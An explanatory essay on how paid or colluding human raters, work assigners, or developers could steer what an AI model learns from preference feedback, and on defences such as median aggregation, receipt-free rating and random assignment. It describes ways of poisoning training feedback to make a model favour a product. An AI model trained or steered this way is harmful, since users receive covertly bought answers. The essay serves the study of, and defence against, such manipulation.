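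A training method is strategyproof if no rater can ever gain by lying. But Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in some cases with k raters, any strategyproof method gives the group at most 1/k of the benefit it would have got from the best model. Here k counts all the raters, including the honest ones, so the limit is a fifth with 5 raters and one five-thousandth with 5,000.

The proof relies on a well-known theorem that a voting rule nobody can manipulate must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options. If the developer always follows one rater, everyone else may hate the result, and if the choice is always between the same two answers, both may be useless.

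Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by making further assumptions, chiefly that the developer can adjust each quality of the model independently of the others. They estimate the weight each rater gives each quality, then take the median, or middle value, across raters. Suppose five raters give warmth weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If the last rater reports 500 instead of 5, the average rises from 3 to 102, but the median is still 3. A rater can still gain a little from lying, because the developer has to estimate the weights from a limited number of comparisons. They prove an upper bound on this gain, which halves when each rater makes four times as many comparisons.

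The median protects against raters who lie to get the model they want, but a bribed rater lies for money. Suppose a payer who wants a very warm model bribes the raters with weights of 1 and 2 to report 500. The median rises from 3 to 5. If he also bribes the third, it rises to 500. He must therefore buy a majority before he can push the model beyond what any honest rater wants. This is a useful protection in a large group but a weak one in a group of five.

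Raters can also do damage without wanting to steer the model. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists deliberate tampering with training data among the method's known problems.

### Putting a price on influence

Some researchers would let people pay for influence over training, under rules that make honesty about what they want their best strategy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes one such proposal by Sun and colleagues (2024), who adapted the VCG auction for cases where several groups want different things from one model.

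Suppose a developer has to choose between versions X and Y. A law firm values X at 50 dollars, while a school values Y at 30 and a hospital values it at 10. X wins by 50 to 40, and the law firm pays 40 dollars, the value the school and hospital lose by not getting Y. If the firm valued X at only 35 dollars and claimed 50, it would win but pay 40 for something worth 35, so it has no reason to exaggerate.

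Secrecy is meant to make influence impossible to buy, while the auction sells it at a price that covers the loss to the other bidders. That price leaves out people who use the model but did not bid, and they get nothing for a change that harms them. Also, 50 dollars means less to a law firm than to a small school. These are the usual objections to letting people buy votes, and the auction does not remove them.

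It is also open to collusion. If the school and the hospital agree to claim 100 dollars each, Y wins by 200 to 50. Neither owes anything, because Y would still have won if either one had claimed nothing. The neighbours in Dal Bó's example likewise lost their green space because no single vote changed the result.

Other proposals pay the raters for honesty. A developer usually cannot check whether a rater really preferred an answer, but can pay a bonus if another rater made the same choice. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan propose a system based on agreement between raters that is meant to reward both effort and truthfulness. They had not yet proved that it does, but said they hoped to.

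Paying raters a bonus when their choices match another rater's would make bribery slightly more expensive. Suppose the bonus is 1 dollar per comparison, and honest choices match 70 percent of the time while bribed ones match 40 percent. A bribed rater then loses 30 cents per comparison on average, which a briber can easily cover. If the briber bribes most of the raters, their choices match each other and they collect the bonus too.

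Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they think payments are often impractical. All the proposals for auctions or bonuses leave the payer able to check what a rater did.

### A secret ballot for raters

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes raters and users as an "electorate" who may have reasons to steer the model. Yet nobody seems to have published a design for receipt-free AI feedback. The comparisons and estimated effects in the following table are therefore inferences from elections.

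| In an election | In AI feedback | What the payer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Voters mark the paper alone in a booth | Raters work in a supervised room without phones | The chance to watch or film a choice |
| The paper goes into a box with all the others | Raters cannot look up or download their past ratings | A receipt |
| Voters can vote again, as in Estonia | Raters can replace a rating later, and only the last one counts | Confidence that the rating he saw will count |
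| Officials mix in decoy ballots that they do not count | The developer chooses at random which ratings to use | Confidence that a rating will have any effect |
| Officials issue the papers only at the polling place | The developer assigns questions at random when work begins | Advance knowledge of whom to bribe |

Removing the history of past ratings is probably the easiest of these changes. A platform that lets raters scroll back through their work gives them proof of their ratings to show a buyer, even if it added the feature to help them correct mistakes.

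Raters could replace their ratings only if some time passed between the rating and the training. A rater could choose B while the payer watched over a video call, then change the choice to A that evening. The developer would have to hide which ratings had been replaced, as with repeat votes in Estonia. It would also have to allow everyone the same number of changes, or a payer could forbid his raters to ask for a change.

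When a developer uses only a random subset of the ratings it collects, the protection comes from collecting more ratings, not from choosing among them at random. Suppose the developer needs 100 ratings, collects 400 and uses a random quarter of them. A payer who wants 15 false ratings among the final 100 has to buy about 60. He would also have to buy 60 to get the same share if the developer used all 400. The developer has to pay for the extra ratings. If a comparison takes a 400-dollar-an-hour lawyer 15 minutes, each rating the developer uses costs 400 dollars instead of 100.

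A developer who wanted to waste a briber's money, as decoy ballots do, would have to employ some raters whose choices never count and let them take bribes.

Random assignment is cheaper and also makes bribery harder. If any of 5,000 raters might get the question about headache pills, a pill maker has to bribe hundreds of people in advance to reach the few who will see it.

### What a payer would have to promise

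Suppose a rater prefers answer A and would need 5 dollars to make up for choosing B, partly because they dislike lying and partly because they might lose the job. A payer promises them money for choosing B. Under the compliance condition used earlier for voters, the rater chooses B if the promised sum, multiplied by how much choosing B raises the chance of being paid, is at least 5 dollars.

The table assumes that the answer most raters choose wins, that a tie goes to B, and that the other raters are equally likely to choose either answer.

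| What the payer can check | How much choosing B raises the chance of payment | Promise needed |
|---|---|---|
| A recording of the choice | 100 percentage points | $5 |
| Nothing | 0 | No sum is enough |
| Whether B won, with 5 raters | 37.5 points | $13 |
| Whether B won, with 5,000 raters | 1.1 points | $443 |

The first two rows apply here as they do to voters. If the payer can see only the result, the effect of hiding a choice depends heavily on the size of the group. In a group of five, a single choice decides the result more than a third of the time, so hiding it raises the price only from 5 dollars to about 13. In a group of 5,000, a single choice almost never decides the result.

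Payment by result is even less attractive when the payer needs more than one rater, as he usually would. With recordings, he could buy 100 of the 5,000 raters for 500 dollars and raise B's chance of winning from about 50 to 93 percent. Without recordings, he would have to pay by result. Once 99 of the raters have switched, the result is less likely to depend on the last one, so he would have to promise each of them about 1,200 dollars, or roughly 120,000 dollars in total.

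Training does not have to work like a majority vote, and the payer could instead pay in proportion to how often the finished model recommends his brand. If 5,000 raters have equal influence, each can change that frequency by only one part in 5,000. For one rater's share of the change to be worth 5 dollars, the payer would have to offer 25,000 dollars for a complete change.

These figures depend on how many people rate a particular subject, which may be far fewer than the model's total number of raters. A developer might have thousands of raters for ordinary conversation and five specialists for questions about a rare disease. A drug company would care mostly about the specialists. As models take on more expert work, developers need more expert raters, so small groups may become more common.

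### Raters' own computers

Many raters work at home, where they can photograph the screen with a phone, and no software on the computer can stop them. A supervised room would prevent this, as a polling place does, but it would be expensive and would exclude people who live far from one.

Employers may also keep their own records. Mercor required Katya to install monitoring software on her computer, according to 凤凰网. Such software might discourage a rater from taking a bribe. But if it records the screen, the employer has proof of what feedback the rater gave, which a dishonest manager could sell to whoever is paying for that feedback.

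### Questions anyone can ask the model

A payer can check the result of the training by asking the finished model as many questions as he likes. The Washington Post counted how often chatbots cited a website called the Ballot Brief in answers about the US midterm elections (quoted in Werdmuller, 2026, *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*). ChatGPT cited it in 22 percent of its answers and Microsoft's Copilot in 75 percent. A company that had paid raters to favour its product could count the product's mentions in the same way.

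If election officials publish totals only for large areas, it is harder to pay voters by result. A developer has no similar option, because a model has to answer narrow questions to be useful. Someone who pays raters can ask the model about one brand of pill or one rare disease. If only a few people rated answers on that subject, the model's answer is evidence of how they rated, just as the total from a very small polling station is evidence of how people voted there. The evidence is imperfect, since an answer can change for reasons unrelated to the paid raters.

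The Ballot Brief also shows that a payer may not need raters. One man runs the site, which he built with AI to influence what chatbots tell people about the election. A company that cannot buy ratings can publish pages for chatbots to cite, much as donors who cannot give openly to a candidate can buy advertisements instead.

### Checking raters without giving them receipts

Developers need to know who gave which rating. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (September 2026) reported that several contractors who helped train ChatGPT had lost their jobs for using AI tools to do the work. The agencies that manage the more than 10,000 such contractors audit them for this. Nobody could do these audits if the ratings were truly anonymous. The median method also requires knowing which ratings came from the same person.

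Britain numbers its ballot papers, and a court can trace them but a vote buyer cannot. A developer could adopt a similar compromise by keeping the link between raters and ratings in a sealed file that only a few auditors could open. Both the raters and the developer would have to trust those auditors.

Even then, the audits could give raters a way to prove to a payer how they had chosen. A rater dismissed for bad work may reasonably ask to see the ratings in question, and a copy of that file would be proof. Chile's donors could similarly get proof of a secret gift through a complaint form. Having an independent reviewer hear the appeal and see the file, without giving the rater a copy, would reduce the problem but be somewhat less fair to the rater.

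Audits are also unlikely to catch many bribes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often answer rating questions without holding a real opinion, or make one up on the spot. In its analysis of existing data, removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts. If honest ratings are this noisy, an auditor will have trouble picking out a few that someone paid for.

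The noise doesn't protect the model either. Random mistakes tend to cancel out as the number of raters grows, but mistakes in the same direction don't. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this argument about raters under psychological strain, and it applies equally to raters who have taken money from the same company.

### Buying the person who assigns the work

A payer can bribe whoever decides which rater sees which question, rather than the raters themselves. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) shows that this person can change what a model learns even if every rater is honest.

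In their example, Alice is more likely than Bob to call an answer about health unsafe and less likely to call an answer about politics unsafe. If Alice rates politics and Bob rates health, the answers will probably look fairly safe. If they swap, both answers are more likely to look unsafe. Each person still rates one answer, so an audit that only counts ratings would not detect the swap.

They tested the idea on existing ratings of how safe chatbot answers were. In one test, each of 104 people judged three answers, and a program used their past ratings to decide who judged which answers. A model trained on the results flagged 72 percent of new answers as unsafe, compared with 16 percent when the assignments ignored past ratings. This was by far the largest effect; with a different selection of answers, the figure rose only from 0 to 5 percent, and in a larger test the increase could have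 been due to chance. In a separate test with 48 people who rated hazards in road videos, the program could push a model's scores up or down by about 3.5 points out of 100.

No one in these tests took a bribe or told a lie, so receipt-free ratings would not have helped. A better remedy is to take the choice of who rates what away from the person who assigns the work. When Liu and colleagues set some of the road-video assignments by a rule that ignored people's ratings, the gap between the models steered up and those steered down shrank. Hiding each rater's history from the company that schedules them should also help, because the program needed those histories to predict their ratings. But the company may need them to find careless raters.

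### A developer who sells influence

Secrecy among raters does not stop a developer from taking money to make its model favour a product. The developer has every rating, decides how much each one counts, and can change the model afterwards without asking any rater. The payer can check that the developer kept the bargain by asking the model a few questions. Unlike a voter, the developer can also sign a contract for ordinary paid promotion, which a court may enforce.

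A developer could publish encrypted ratings, as some online voting systems do with ballots, so that raters could confirm the developer had received theirs. But this would not show outsiders how the developer used the ratings in training, or what else it trained the model on.

Receipt-free feedback could make a dishonest developer harder to catch. Suppose 500 raters consistently preferred the cheapest pill, but the finished model recommends an expensive brand. If the raters had kept copies of their work, they could compare them and show a journalist or regulator that the model did not reflect their choices. Receipt-free feedback rules out such copies because they would also let someone paying for particular ratings check that he got them.
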